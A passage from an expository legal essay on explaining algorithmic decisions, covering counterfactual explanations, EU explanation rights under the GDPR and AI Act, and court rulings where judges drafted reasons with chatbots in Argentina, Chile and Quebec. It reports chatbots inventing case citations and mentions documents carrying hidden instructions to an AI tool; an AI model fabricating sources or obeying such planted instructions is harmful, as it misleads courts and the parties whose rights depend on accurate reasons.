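If the bank sends her these weights, she will see the bill and can produce the receipt. A formula this short is probably intelligible enough to satisfy the CJEU, which objected to complex formulas. If the formula had hundreds of inputs, she might never find the bill among them.

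A counterfactual is easier to read, but the bank has several to choose from:

- aged 25 or over: 50, accepted
- in another district: 45, accepted
- without the unpaid bill: 45, accepted
- without the two moves: 35, refused

If the bank tells her about the bill, she has what she needs. But it could instead truthfully tell her that it would have lent to someone with her record in another district. She would not learn of the error, and she might take the statement as advice. If she moved, the program would count a third move and give her 40, so the bank would refuse her again.

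The bank could also explain its decision on legal grounds. Górski reports that the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The bank might write that it has to assess her ability to repay, that her record contains an unpaid bill, and that this makes repayment doubtful. She could answer that she has paid the bill. She could also object that her district reflects her neighbours' finances rather than her own, but only if the bank mentioned the district. The unpaid bill would seem reason enough, so the bank could leave out her district and age without the letter looking incomplete.

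### Choosing which "what if" to ask

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote examine how much a counterfactual helps someone who wants a decision overturned. They define contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked or reviewed. The information must show a serious enough possibility of a mistake to trigger a review, but it need not prove one. In the loan example, learning that the unpaid bill changed the result would meet this standard, and the receipt could then settle the matter.

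Researchers mostly design counterfactual explanations to give people advice they can act on, so their tools search for factors people can change, such as their savings. But someone contesting a decision often needs to know whether it depended on fixed traits such as her race, sex or age, because the law may forbid using them.

The two sides also have opposing interests. A company that has discriminated against an applicant can choose a harmless counterfactual from several true ones, a practice called explanation hacking. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals an unlawful influence, even if a smaller change to some other fact would also have reversed the decision.

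Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A program might reject a Black woman, and also reject her if it is told only that she is white or only that she is a man, but accept a white man with the same record. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. For *n* characteristics with one alternative each, the number of combinations to test is

2ⁿ − 1

which is 3 for two characteristics, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten.

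Even with the right counterfactual, a litigant may need other evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after employers used a personality test. To build a case, he first needed to show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to connect his result to the disorder and show that the disorder did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this last point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

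A program can also rely on a generally sound pattern that does not fit the person. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital program predicts that a vegan named Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets are often low in iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, we would have predicted a low risk" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern fails. The bail defendant's hospital stay supports a similar objection, though one that is easier to recognise.

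Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are the wrong tool for a plain data error, because it is simpler to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct. The GDPR already gives people the right to see their data, and counterfactuals complement that right. Glenn Rodríguez could have used a counterfactual for one answer to show whether the mistake in his COMPAS data affected his score.

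Huang and Grote would let people ask a program their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information about others. They admit that the arrangement would be expensive but do not say how much expense is tolerable. In litigation, a lawyer working with an expert could act as the case worker, at least for clients who can pay or who receive legal aid.

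The CJEU's suggestion is vulnerable to this argument because the judges did not say who chooses which data to change, or how many changes a company must report. A single harmless counterfactual would leave the loan applicant unaware of most of the data the program used, so it should fail the CJEU's standard. A national court that takes the purpose of the right seriously would have reason to let her ask about the bill, the district and her age.

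### Górski's case for including legal grounds

Górski argues that the right to an explanation must include a legal justification, in which the company sets out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. He calls this "justifiable AI". In his view, a company that sends people only technical details formally complies with the law but leaves them no better able to protect themselves.

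Górski relies mainly on consumer credit law. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the 2023 directive entitles the applicant to a clear explanation of the logic and risks of that processing, and of its significance and effects on the decision. Górski reads "significance" and "effects" as requiring more than an account of the calculation. He also cites experiments in which lawyers received texts that highlighted the passages that most influenced a program's output. The lawyers were unsure how to use the highlighting, because they were used to facts and arguments.

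His comparison with expert witnesses is more persuasive. Polish judges may consult an expert but are not bound by the expert's opinion, and they cannot justify a judgment just by writing that an expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score from an agency should have to explain its decision in the same way. The comparison fits judges even better than banks, since judges already have a duty to give reasons.

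The CJEU's ruling partly supports Górski. Like him, the judges rejected bare formulas and asked what would help the person contest the decision. But they required an account of the principles the company actually applied, which is on the technical side of his distinction between discovery and justification. The loan applicant needs the account of the program to know that the bank used her district, and the legal grounds to know whether it was allowed to.

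Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications using information from technical explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to catch errors. He acknowledges that they sometimes present false information as fact. A model given a poor approximation of the scoring program could also turn it into a confident legal argument.

### Why the GDPR rarely helps against a judge

The right CK relied on covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A judge who reads a risk rating, hears the defence and then rules is not making that kind of decision. A separate directive also governs most data processing in criminal justice, so the GDPR would not have helped someone in Loomis's position.

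In *SCHUFA* (2023), an earlier case about a German credit agency, the CJEU interpreted "solely" broadly. Górski explains that a score can itself count as the automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. On this reading, D&B had made a decision about CK even though the phone operator turned her down. A civil litigant might argue that a forecast judges nearly always follow is also a decision. But *SCHUFA* was about contracts, and a judge could weaken the argument by writing that she also considered other factors, as Judge Horne did in *Loomis*.

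So the right no longer applies once a person plays a real part in the decision. But Huang and Grote point out that human involvement makes a decision harder to contest, because the affected person must find out both what the program recommended and what the human did with it. A judge, for example, may misuse a sound rating or correct a bad one.

If a country allowed a program to decide small claims on its own, Article 15 would in principle apply. The right to contest in Article 22(3) would not apply directly, because it covers only automated decisions based on a contract or consent. The national law authorising the program would have to contain its own safeguards.

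Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy and a fair trial, supports a more general argument. *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19, 2022) concerned the automated screening of air passengers. According to Górski's summary, the CJEU recognised that AI can produce decisions whose reasoning nobody can trace, which may deprive people of their Article 47 rights. A court cannot properly review a border official's decision if neither side can find out why the program flagged the passenger. The same reasoning could apply on appeal, when a trial judge has relied on an opaque program and the higher court cannot tell whether it misled her. However, the Charter binds national courts only when they apply EU law, which many ordinary trials do not involve.

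### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act suits judges better because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A deployer can be a public authority, according to the definition in *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

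Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk systems. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that point 8(a) covers systems "intended to be used by a judicial authority", or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. ADELE, the pilot system that predicts outcomes for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, seems to fit. It is less clear whether an ordinary chatbot is covered when a judge uses it for a judgment, because its maker did not design it for courts.

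Annex III also includes systems that police or prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of a decision from the deployer that took it. If a police laboratory runs the program and a judge convicts the defendant, the deployer did not take the decision, so the defendant might have no claim under Article 86 to an explanation of the conviction.

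Article 6(3) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. These include systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and some that check work a person has completed. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A program that warns a judge that her draft departs from earlier decisions might be exempt if it is not meant to influence her without proper review. The losing party would then have no right under Article 86 to learn about the warning, even if it had led the judge to change her decision. The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

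Where Article 86 does apply, its wording requires less in one respect than the CJEU's interpretation of the GDPR. A judge has to explain the system's role and the main elements of her decision, but the article does not expressly require her to explain how the system reached its output. In the bail case, she might write that the program rated the defendant as high risk, that she gave this some weight because of his two missed hearings, and that she rejected his account of the hospital stay. That would tell him more about her reasoning than the justices in *Loomis* required, but it would not tell him that the program had counted his youth.

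The European consumer organisation BEUC wants more than this. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. The CJEU relied on the same purpose when it interpreted the GDPR, so it could read Article 86 in a similar way. If it did, the defendant could ask what had raised his rating. A judge often could not answer without help from the software's maker, so courts have good reason to obtain the necessary information before they start using a system.

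Article 86(3) restricts the right to cases where it "is not otherwise provided for under Union law". Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because consumer credit law already gives borrowers a right to an explanation. The effect on courts is less certain. The clause excludes Article 86 only to the extent that other EU law provides the same right. A government might argue that the right to a fair trial already obliges judges to state the main elements of their decisions, but that duty does not clearly require a judge to describe the part AI played. Article 86(2) also allows exceptions under EU or national law.

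### A right with little to apply to before December 2027

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. The official text on EUR-Lex postpones the main rules on high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The amendments do not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but the postponed rules include the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 therefore probably has little practical effect until December 2027.

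Some litigants may have to wait longer, because the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a court installs a program before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, people who lose cases there may have no right to an explanation under Article 86 until August 2030.

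## The Esquel robbery conviction: reasons drafted with a chatbot

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a judge who writes part of a judgment with an ordinary chatbot. Two Argentine courts have had to decide whether to uphold a conviction in such a case. An appeal chamber annulled the conviction in 2025 because nobody could tell how the judge had arrived at his reasons. The province's highest court reversed that decision in 2026, holding that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge states, not the tools he used to write them.

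On 17 November 2023 someone broke a window of a flat in Esquel, a town in the Patagonian province of Chubut, and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. Police copied recordings from security cameras at three nearby addresses. An inspector who watched them saw a man in blue overalls and dark glasses get out of a grey Renault Clio, and said he recognised him as Raúl Payalef. A forensic expert compared the recordings with photographs of Payalef and of a Clio that police had seized at his home. The images did not allow precise measurements, but the expert found that the man looked very much like Payalef and that the cars had the same sticker and dents.

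Payalef's defence was that he had been working near another town that day, and three witnesses supported him. Police never found the dollars. His lawyer, Horacio Hernández, argued that a resemblance means little in Esquel, where many people share Payalef's Mapuche ancestry.

Hernández also challenged the validity of the recordings and of the expert's report. He had seen no official record of how the police copied the recordings. The expert's report was dated 8 January, although the notice to the parties had set the examination for 3 January. Hernández said this change had stopped him from taking part and checking which material the expert used.

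Judge Carlos Richeri rejected both objections, and on 4 June 2025 he sentenced Payalef to two and a half years in prison. He wrote at the start of the judgment that he would use simple language so that the accused could understand how he reached his decision. He answered the objections in point IV, and the line just above it reads "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

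### Why the appeal chamber annulled the conviction

Hernández appealed against the conviction and sentence without mentioning AI. The three appeal judges noticed the line while reading Richeri's answer to his objections. On 15 October 2025, they annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025).

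Chubut's highest court had adopted guidelines in 2025 that let judges use generative AI for tasks such as drafting and summarising, so using a chatbot was not in itself the fault. The guidelines require judges to check the AI's output, protect personal data and make every decision themselves. The appeal judges agreed that Richeri had not met these conditions, but each wrote a separate opinion stressing different failures.

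Judge Carina Estefanía thought that he had probably delegated the decision. Argentine law guarantees trial by the "natural judge", meaning the judge whom the law had assigned to such cases before the events took place. Chubut's procedural code also forbids judges to delegate their judicial functions, even to their own staff. In her view, a judge who lets a program supply the grounds of his ruling breaks both rules. Point IV was also central to the case because it settled whether the two most important pieces of evidence were valid.

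Judge Martín Zacchino was more cautious. He could not tell whether Richeri had asked the chatbot to tidy up his own text or the chatbot had devised the legal answer. The judgment did not name the program, the instructions Richeri gave it or the details of the case he entered. The words "without citations" added to the problem, because a reader could no longer check which sources the reasoning relied on. Zacchino concluded that reasons whose origin was so unclear were not adequate.

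Judge Hernán Dal Verme reached the same result by treating point IV as a "dogmatic" answer. Under Chubut's code, dogmatic assertions cannot replace reasons, and he put text of unknown authorship in that category. He checked the record of Richeri's oral verdict for the missing reasons, but Richeri had only said that he had dealt with the objections. Dal Verme also asked whether the chatbot had information about Payalef's earlier convictions for property crimes, and whether that had influenced its answer. Hernández could not raise this objection in his appeal because he did not know that a chatbot had been used.

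The complaint about personal data is the weakest of the chamber's grounds. Estefanía inferred that Richeri had probably not removed names before using the chatbot, because Point IV names the defendant, the inspector and the expert. But a judgment would normally name these people, and Richeri could have added the names afterwards. Even if he typed them into the chatbot, a new trial would not get the information back.

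The chamber also said that a judge must record in the judgment what help he asked for. The guidelines, in the passages it quotes, do not expressly require this. Estefanía derived the duty from the general principles of transparency and supervision. Other courts have since put this duty in writing, including the highest court of La Pampa province, whose protocol requires staff to identify documents made with AI (El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial en la Justicia* (2026) reports it).

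Payalef's lawyer had asked for an acquittal, but the chamber ordered a new trial. Zacchino reasoned that if the chamber answered the objections itself, it would be deciding them for the first time, and Payalef would lose his right to have a second court review the answer. The terms of the new trial favoured him. The chamber barred the prosecution from playing the recordings, which it had not played at the original trial, and the new judge could not impose a heavier sentence.

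### Why the highest court reversed the decision

Two prosecutors took the case to the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut. On 13 March 2026 its five judges set the annulment aside in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*.

The judges started from the law on annulment, which is an exceptional measure in Chubut. A court may annul a judgment only if a fault seriously affected a constitutional guarantee or concretely harmed a party. The judges saw neither here. The guidelines on AI bind judges as a professional duty, and a judge who ignores them may have to answer for it, but the guidelines do not add grounds for annulment to those in the code.

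The judges then distinguished a judge's deliberation from his stated reasons. Reading scholarship, talking to colleagues and using software are part of deliberation, which the code makes secret. A judge does not have to list the materials he used or rejected, because having to do so would threaten his independence. But he must give the parties logical reasons that others can check. An appeal court asks whether those reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent.

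On this view, the chamber should have accepted that the reasons belonged to the judge who signed them and then decided whether they were good enough. Nobody could reconstruct how he wrote the judgment, but that did not prove that anyone else had decided the case. Still, the highest court repeated that AI may never be an independent source of decisions, and that a judge's control over it must be real, critical and complete before he issues the judgment.

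The highest court sent the case back to the appeal chamber, where different judges had to answer Hernández's original objections and follow the ruling on AI. No report of their decision seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the conviction still stands. When the highest court ruled, Payalef had waited nine months for an appeal court to consider whether the evidence against him was valid.

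The appeal chamber had also asked the highest court to look into Richeri's conduct. According to Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026), Chubut's judicial council closed a misconduct case against him on 19 November 2026. Three lawyers had brought that case over other matters, including courses he sold online and his social media posts, so its closure does not show that anyone has cleared him over the chatbot.

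### Is a reason of unknown origin a missing reason?

The appeal chamber's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A convicted person is entitled to reasons that come from the judge.
2. The leftover line shows that a chatbot produced at least the wording of point IV.
3. Nobody can tell whether the judge or the chatbot reached the conclusion.
4. Reasons of unknown origin are no better than missing reasons.
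5. The judgment therefore lacks reasons on a decisive point, and is void.

The fourth step is doubtful. When the Spanish courts in *Ruiz Torija* and *Hiro Balani* ignored an argument, the losing side had nothing to respond to. Point IV, however, contains two replies to Hernández, that he has not shown what harm the missing police records did and that experts often date a report later than the examination. He can dispute both without knowing who or what wrote them.

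Another difficulty, which Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) raises in *Copiar y pegar*, is that law clerks and other court staff often draft judgments for judges to revise and sign, including at the US Supreme Court, and nobody seriously argues that this deprives the parties of their natural judge. Unlike a chatbot, a clerk has read the file, owes the court confidentiality and can face discipline. But a clerk's reasoning becomes the judge's only when the judge examines the draft critically and adopts it. A judge can also do this with a chatbot's draft, or fail to do it with a clerk's.

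If that is right, the chamber should have focused less on who wrote point IV and more on whether Richeri had checked it. Giammalva Bonfigli thinks the leftover line proves he had not, because it shows that he did not even read the whole text he signed. That is the most natural explanation, although a judge could also study every argument and miss a stray line above a heading.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong such a line is as evidence of delegation. Suppose 100 judges use a chatbot on a disputed point. Eighty decide the point themselves and want help with the wording, while 20 let the chatbot decide. Judges who delegate probably read the result less carefully, so suppose 10% of them leave a stray line in the judgment, compared with 2% of the others.

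judges who delegated and left a line: 20 × 0.10 = 2

judges who decided for themselves and left a line: 80 × 0.02 = 1.6

The line raises the probability of delegation from 20% to about 56% (2 ÷ 3.6). This is a good reason to ask the judge what he did, but it leaves a lot of doubt about whether he delegated. The other 18 judges who delegated go unnoticed because they didn't leave the line in. Giammalva Bonfigli writes that looking for traces catches carelessness rather than delegation. Estefanía conceded that the chamber would never have discovered the use of the chatbot without the leftover line.

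### A duty that a defendant cannot enforce

The highest court's argument has a different weakness:

1. A court may annul a judgment only for a serious breach of a guarantee or for concrete harm.
2. The right to a defence requires the judge to state reasons that others can check.
3. How the judge arrived at those reasons is part of his secret deliberation.
4. Doubt about how he arrived at them does not prove that he let someone or something else decide.
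5. The leftover line therefore cannot justify annulment, and the appeal chamber should have reviewed the stated reasons.

Each step is reasonable on its own, and the second resembles the theory that only justifying reasons matter. But the highest court also says that a judge may not delegate his decision. A defendant who suspects that his judge did so has to prove it, and the third step keeps him from learning what the judge asked the chatbot. He would need a confession or a very lucky find, and in Payalef's case even a lucky find was not enough. In practice, only a disciplinary body can still enforce the ban on delegation, and it would first have to learn of the breach.

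The two courts therefore disagree mainly about who should bear the uncertainty. The appeal chamber resolved it in favour of the defendant, and the highest court in favour of the judgment. It seems fairer to put the burden on the person who could most easily have removed the doubt. Richeri could easily have kept a copy of his exchange with the chatbot, whereas Payalef had no means of getting one. But a new trial is a drastic response to such a doubt, since the victims and all the witnesses have to return. The chamber could first have asked Richeri for the exchange, or for a statement of what he had used the chatbot for.

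Whether it was allowed to ask depends on how far the secrecy of deliberation extends. The usual reasons for secrecy are strong. A judge who had to disclose every doubt and discarded draft would face repeated questions from the losing side, and might avoid even considering unpopular results. These reasons also apply to the log of this judge's chatbot use, which may record half-formed ideas. However, if he used an ordinary commercial service, he had already shared his deliberation with a private company. Withholding the log from the defendant would still protect him from pressure by the parties, but it would not make the deliberation fully secret.

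Answering a narrow question can also reveal much less than disclosing a whole log. Colombia's Constitutional Court asked such a question in a case that Giammalva Bonfigli compares with Esquel. A judge had ruled that an autistic boy did not have to make copayments for his therapy, and had printed his questions to ChatGPT and its answers at the end of the judgment. When the Constitutional Court asked him to explain, he said he had consulted ChatGPT only after deciding. In ruling T-323 of 2024, the court accepted this and found that he had not delegated the decision.

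The Colombian court thus treated at least one fact about the judge's deliberation as open to inquiry, namely whether he decided before consulting ChatGPT. But this test is easy to pass, because nobody could confirm the order of events and any judge in that position has an incentive to say he decided first. Judge Horne had a similar incentive to say he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody could confirm that either. Printing the exchange was more useful to the parties, who could see which statements came from ChatGPT and dispute them.

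Another Argentine court has applied the requirement of harm to a lawyer. In August 2026, Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reported that a criminal appeal court in Morón had found pieces of a chatbot conversation in a lawyer's written appeal. The court held that the use of AI alone did not invalidate the document, and that the consequences depended on the quality of the objections and on any harm done. This rule is easier to defend for a lawyer than for a judge, because a lawyer's job is to supply arguments, and the court can assess those on their merits wherever they came from. A judge also has to supply arguments, but the parties are entitled to his decision as well, and the quality of the text is poor evidence of whether he made one.

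### What an appeal court could find in point IV

The highest court told the appeal chamber to judge the reasons as written. This approach can reveal a lot, because three passages in point IV look wrong even to a reader who knows nothing about the chatbot.

| What point IV says | What the appeal judges' account shows |
|---|---|
| The video evidence was "presented and reproduced" | The prosecution submitted the recordings but never played them at the trial |
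| The defence has not explained how the date of the report affected its right to check the expert's work | Hernández had said repeatedly that the change of date stopped him from taking part |
| The judge held both pieces of evidence valid for the assessment he "developed in the following pages" | He seems to have weighed the evidence before deciding whether it was valid |

In a footnote, Zacchino pointed out the error about the video, and Estefanía criticised the reversed order. The mistake about the video is the most serious. Richeri presided over the trial, so he should have known that nobody had played the recordings. The mistake also made the evidence look stronger than it was, because it suggested that he had seen the man on the video himself, when he had only heard the inspector and the expert describe him.

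The highest court did not mention this error in its ruling. Yet the error comes close to the concrete harm the court was looking for, because the reasons for a conviction misstate what the judge saw. Hernández had complained in his appeal that the prosecution never showed the video, so the new panel was free to consider that complaint. He could win on this point under the highest court's own approach, without anyone needing to discuss the chatbot.

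An appeal court can discover the mistakes about the video and the date only by comparing the judgment with the trial record, because both sentences are clear and sound plausible. Chatbot prose often reads this way, which makes the comparison more important. But a court with a heavy workload may have little time for it unless the losing side points to the error.

Even a careful comparison cannot establish that the judge failed to exercise his own judgment. A tired judge who wrote every word himself could misremember whether the court had watched a video, and a judge who let a chatbot decide could check its statements against the record and sign a ruling without any errors. The comparison detects bad reasons, which often accompany a lack of judgment but can also occur without it. Neither court in Chubut had a reliable way to tell whether a judge had thought about the objections.

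How much this matters depends on the question the judge had to answer. Whether a missing police record invalidates a recording is mostly a question of law. An appeal court can answer it independently, so it has little need to know how the trial judge reached his answer. But an appeal court cannot easily reassess whether to believe three witnesses who say that the defendant was at work, because it did not hear them give evidence, and a judge could give acceptable reasons for believing or disbelieving them. If a chatbot had chosen the answer, nothing in the text would show it. The leftover line concerns only point IV, but it leaves the reader wondering how Richeri wrote the rest.

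A judge who has a chatbot draft the reasons also misses the thinking that writing them prompts, and no later review can make up for that. Zacchino quoted the Argentine jurist Fernando Díaz Cantón, who agrees with the highest court that a judge's unexpressed reasoning does not count as reasons, however good it was. Díaz Cantón adds, much like Lord Justice Henry in *Flannery*, that having to write reasons makes a judge think harder. If Richeri had written the sentence about the video himself, he might have asked himself whether he had actually watched it.

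### Citations that nobody could find

In another Argentine case, an appeal court did find enough in the text of a decision to annul it. *Ruling Annulled due to Unverified Citations Using AI*, a note by the Argentine law firm Marval, describes a fee dispute in a case about a person's legal capacity. A family court in Olavarría had refused to set the fees that the Official Curator, a public official, had requested. It based the core of its reasoning on legal scholarship and earlier rulings.

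The appeal judges in Azul asked the departmental library and then the family court itself for these sources, but could not find them. They inferred that someone had used AI badly, and warned about "hallucinations", the false but convincing statements that language models sometimes produce. Because the citations were an essential part of the reasoning, the judges held that the family court had not met its duty to give reasons. They annulled the decision and sent the case back.

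Unlike the annulment in Esquel, this ruling is compatible with the view of Chubut's highest court. The fault in the Olavarría decision lay in its stated reasons, and anyone with access to a library could discover it. The inference about AI was unnecessary, because the decision would have had the same defect, and the official the same ground of appeal, if the family judge had invented the sources without software or copied them from an unreliable book.

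The Olavarría decision failed because it contained citations that others could check. In Esquel, someone removed the citations from point IV before Richeri signed it. We do not know what they were or whether they were genuine, and he may have dropped them only because he had promised to write simply. But if a chatbot had invented them, deleting them would have hidden the best evidence that it had. A court that reviews only what the judge wrote should therefore be suspicious of legal conclusions without sources, or judges will learn that it is safer to cite nothing.

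Checking citations shows whether the sources exist and support the legal statements, but not whether the judge applied them to the right facts. Even if every source in the Olavarría decision had been real, the judge could still have left the outcome to a chatbot. The appeal court did not need to settle whether that had happened, because the failure of the reasons was enough to decide the case.

### The prompt in the Santiago ruling

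A Chilean appeal ruling showed more of how it was drafted than the Esquel judgment did. La Prensa Austral's *Escándalo en tribunales* (2026) reports that an agricultural company had sued over an unpaid promissory note for about 54,600 US dollars. The Eleventh Civil Court of Santiago decided the case, one side appealed, and the Ninth Chamber of the Santiago Court of Appeals signed its ruling on 6 October 2026. The ruling still contained the prompt, which told an AI system to act as an appeal judge and write the reasoning of a judgment "[rechazando/acogiendo]" (rejecting or upholding) the appeal.

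Nobody had chosen between the two words. The prompt was most likely a template for use in many cases, and someone was supposed to delete one word once the judges had decided. In that case, people still chose the result. But someone may have submitted the prompt with both words in it and left the choice to the system. The newspaper's quotation doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the system's answer made it into the ruling.

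The template is worrying even if the more favourable explanation is true. The user enters the result first and then asks for reasons, and the same instructions would produce a justification for the opposite result. Reasons written this way give the losing side no evidence of why the judges decided as they did, and writing them doesn't test whether the result is right.

A human clerk may receive much the same instruction, to write up the result once the judges have voted. But a clerk who has read the file may tell the judges that the reasons will not hold up, and a template for either outcome has no place for that answer. A language model can point out weaknesses in a case if someone asks it to, but the quoted instructions were only for a draft.

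The ruling itself gives a reader little to check. In its operative part, the chamber confirms the Civil Court's decision of 16 August 2024 in view of the record. Anyone can use the date and case number to find that decision and read its reasons, and appeal courts in many countries may adopt the lower court's reasons when they agree with them. But the chamber's wording would fit any unsuccessful appeal, whether or not a chatbot was used, so it does not show that the appeal judges considered the arguments against the decision.

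A Chilean court that followed Chubut's highest court would disregard the prompt and ask whether the stated reasons answered the appeal. If it followed the Esquel appeal chamber instead, it would treat the prompt itself as a ground for annulment, since nobody can tell how the system was used. The losing side might do better under the first, narrower approach, because failure to answer a decisive argument is a familiar ground of complaint and requires no proof about software.

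The Ninth Chamber reacted faster than the courts in Chubut. It told the Chilean broadcaster Bío Bío that it knew about the problem, had asked the court's rapporteur (a lawyer who prepares cases for the judges) to report on the document within 24 hours, and had issued a correction. The rapporteur was asked how the document came about. If a party had asked the same thing, Chubut's highest court would regard the answer as part of secret deliberation. The newspaper does not report what the correction changed. If it only removed the prompt, the losing side learned nothing more about why the appeal had failed.

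## Quebec's ban on AI-drafted reasons and the case for disclosure

The courts in Chubut and Santiago had to deal with traces of a chatbot in rulings that judges had already signed. Courts can instead decide in advance what judges may do with AI and what they must tell the parties. In September 2026, Quebec's courts told judges not to use generative AI to write any of their reasons. Courts in Argentina's Río Negro province let software prepare most of their administrative rulings. Colombia's Constitutional Court lets judges use AI if they disclose it.

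### Invented case law in a Quebec judgment

In March 2026 La Presse reported on a commercial fraud case that had ended in a judgment of more than $120 million. According to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*, the defendants have appealed and allege that the Quebec Superior Court cited Supreme Court of Canada decisions that do not exist. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, and invented citations are only circumstantial evidence of it. The lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) nevertheless presents the judge's use of AI as fact in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*.

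Canadian courts had already seen AI misused in litigants' documents. Vernier (2026), in *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA*, counts 284 Canadian rulings that note a misuse of AI, 37 of them in Quebec. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the fraud case made judges feel an urgent need for rules on their own use of AI.

In April 2026 the Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's decision in a dispute between an association of care homes and Quebec's health agency. Justice Martin Sheehan found that central parts of the arbitrator's reasoning relied on scholarship and rulings that did not exist (BLG, *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, 2026). The lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) explains that the judgment rests on the maxim "he who decides must hear", under which parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled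 to that person's own decision. The Esquel appeal chamber had made a similar argument before a higher court reversed it. Its evidence was a stray line in a judgment, and the invented sources gave Sheehan firmer evidence.

### What Quebec judges may use AI for

The four courts' joint guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, apply to judges of the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Quebec and the municipal courts. Judges may consider using generative AI for

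- correcting, rephrasing or translating text they wrote themselves, except draft judgments
- administrative tasks unconnected with legal reasoning
- a chronology of facts they have already identified
- a purely descriptive summary of a document or of testimony
- finding information in a particular document that they give the tool.

They have to check everything against the source and keep confidential or identifying data out of the tool. They should not use generative AI for

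- legal reasoning
- analysing facts or weighing evidence and credibility
- determining who wins
- drafting any part of the analysis, the justification or the orders
- looking for outside information that could affect the decision and that the parties have had no chance to discuss.

The courts call all this a set of recommendations, although they also write that judges "must not" use AI to formulate reasons. Judges don't have to tell the parties about any use of AI. In an optional checklist at the end, the courts ask them only whether a "hypothetical disclosure" of their use would harm public confidence.

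The courts justify the restrictions partly by the nature of judging. They say generative AI lacks judgement, conscience and accountability, and cannot understand the human and social context of a case. They add that its workings are largely opaque, which they consider reason enough for caution, and that no court yet has a secure, approved tool.

These grounds would support different rules. If the main problem is the lack of a secure tool, the restrictions could end once the courts have one. The Superior Court has already experimented with this in a pilot project that let some 20 judges use AI for research, translation and draft judgments (Millán, 2025, *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*). The court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* limits the project to supporting judges and rules out automating legal reasoning. But if judging has to be human, a better tool would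 not justify lifting the restrictions. The chief justices take this second view in their press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), which says that generative AI cannot do the judging "even in part".

Opacity is the weakest reason for the courts to let AI correct a judge's spelling but not draft her reasons, because the same opaque model does both. She may accept a correction because she can see whether it is right. She can check much of a draft in the same way, although she cannot check what she would have thought if she had never seen it.

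The optional checklist addresses this risk with questions about whether the judge worked out her own analysis before opening the tool, avoided using the tool's text as a starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier thinking. The drafters seem to share Lord Justice Henry's view that reasons matter partly because writing them makes a judge think. On that view, disclosure cannot replace the ban, because telling the parties afterwards that the judge used a chatbot does not supply the thinking she skipped.

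### Is a purely descriptive summary possible?

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the principle but argues in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) that a judge can either abstain whenever the rules are unclear or conclude that she cannot use AI at all. She may not enter her notes on a pending case or anything confidential. She may enter the parties' documents only after checking them for hidden instructions to the tool, and the courts don't explain how to check. This leaves her little use for AI beyond correcting mistakes in her other writing.

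His complaint is slightly overstated, since the guidelines list permitted uses and their conditions. But he is right that the conditions leave few cases in which a judge could rely on the list. The checklist warns that very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories.

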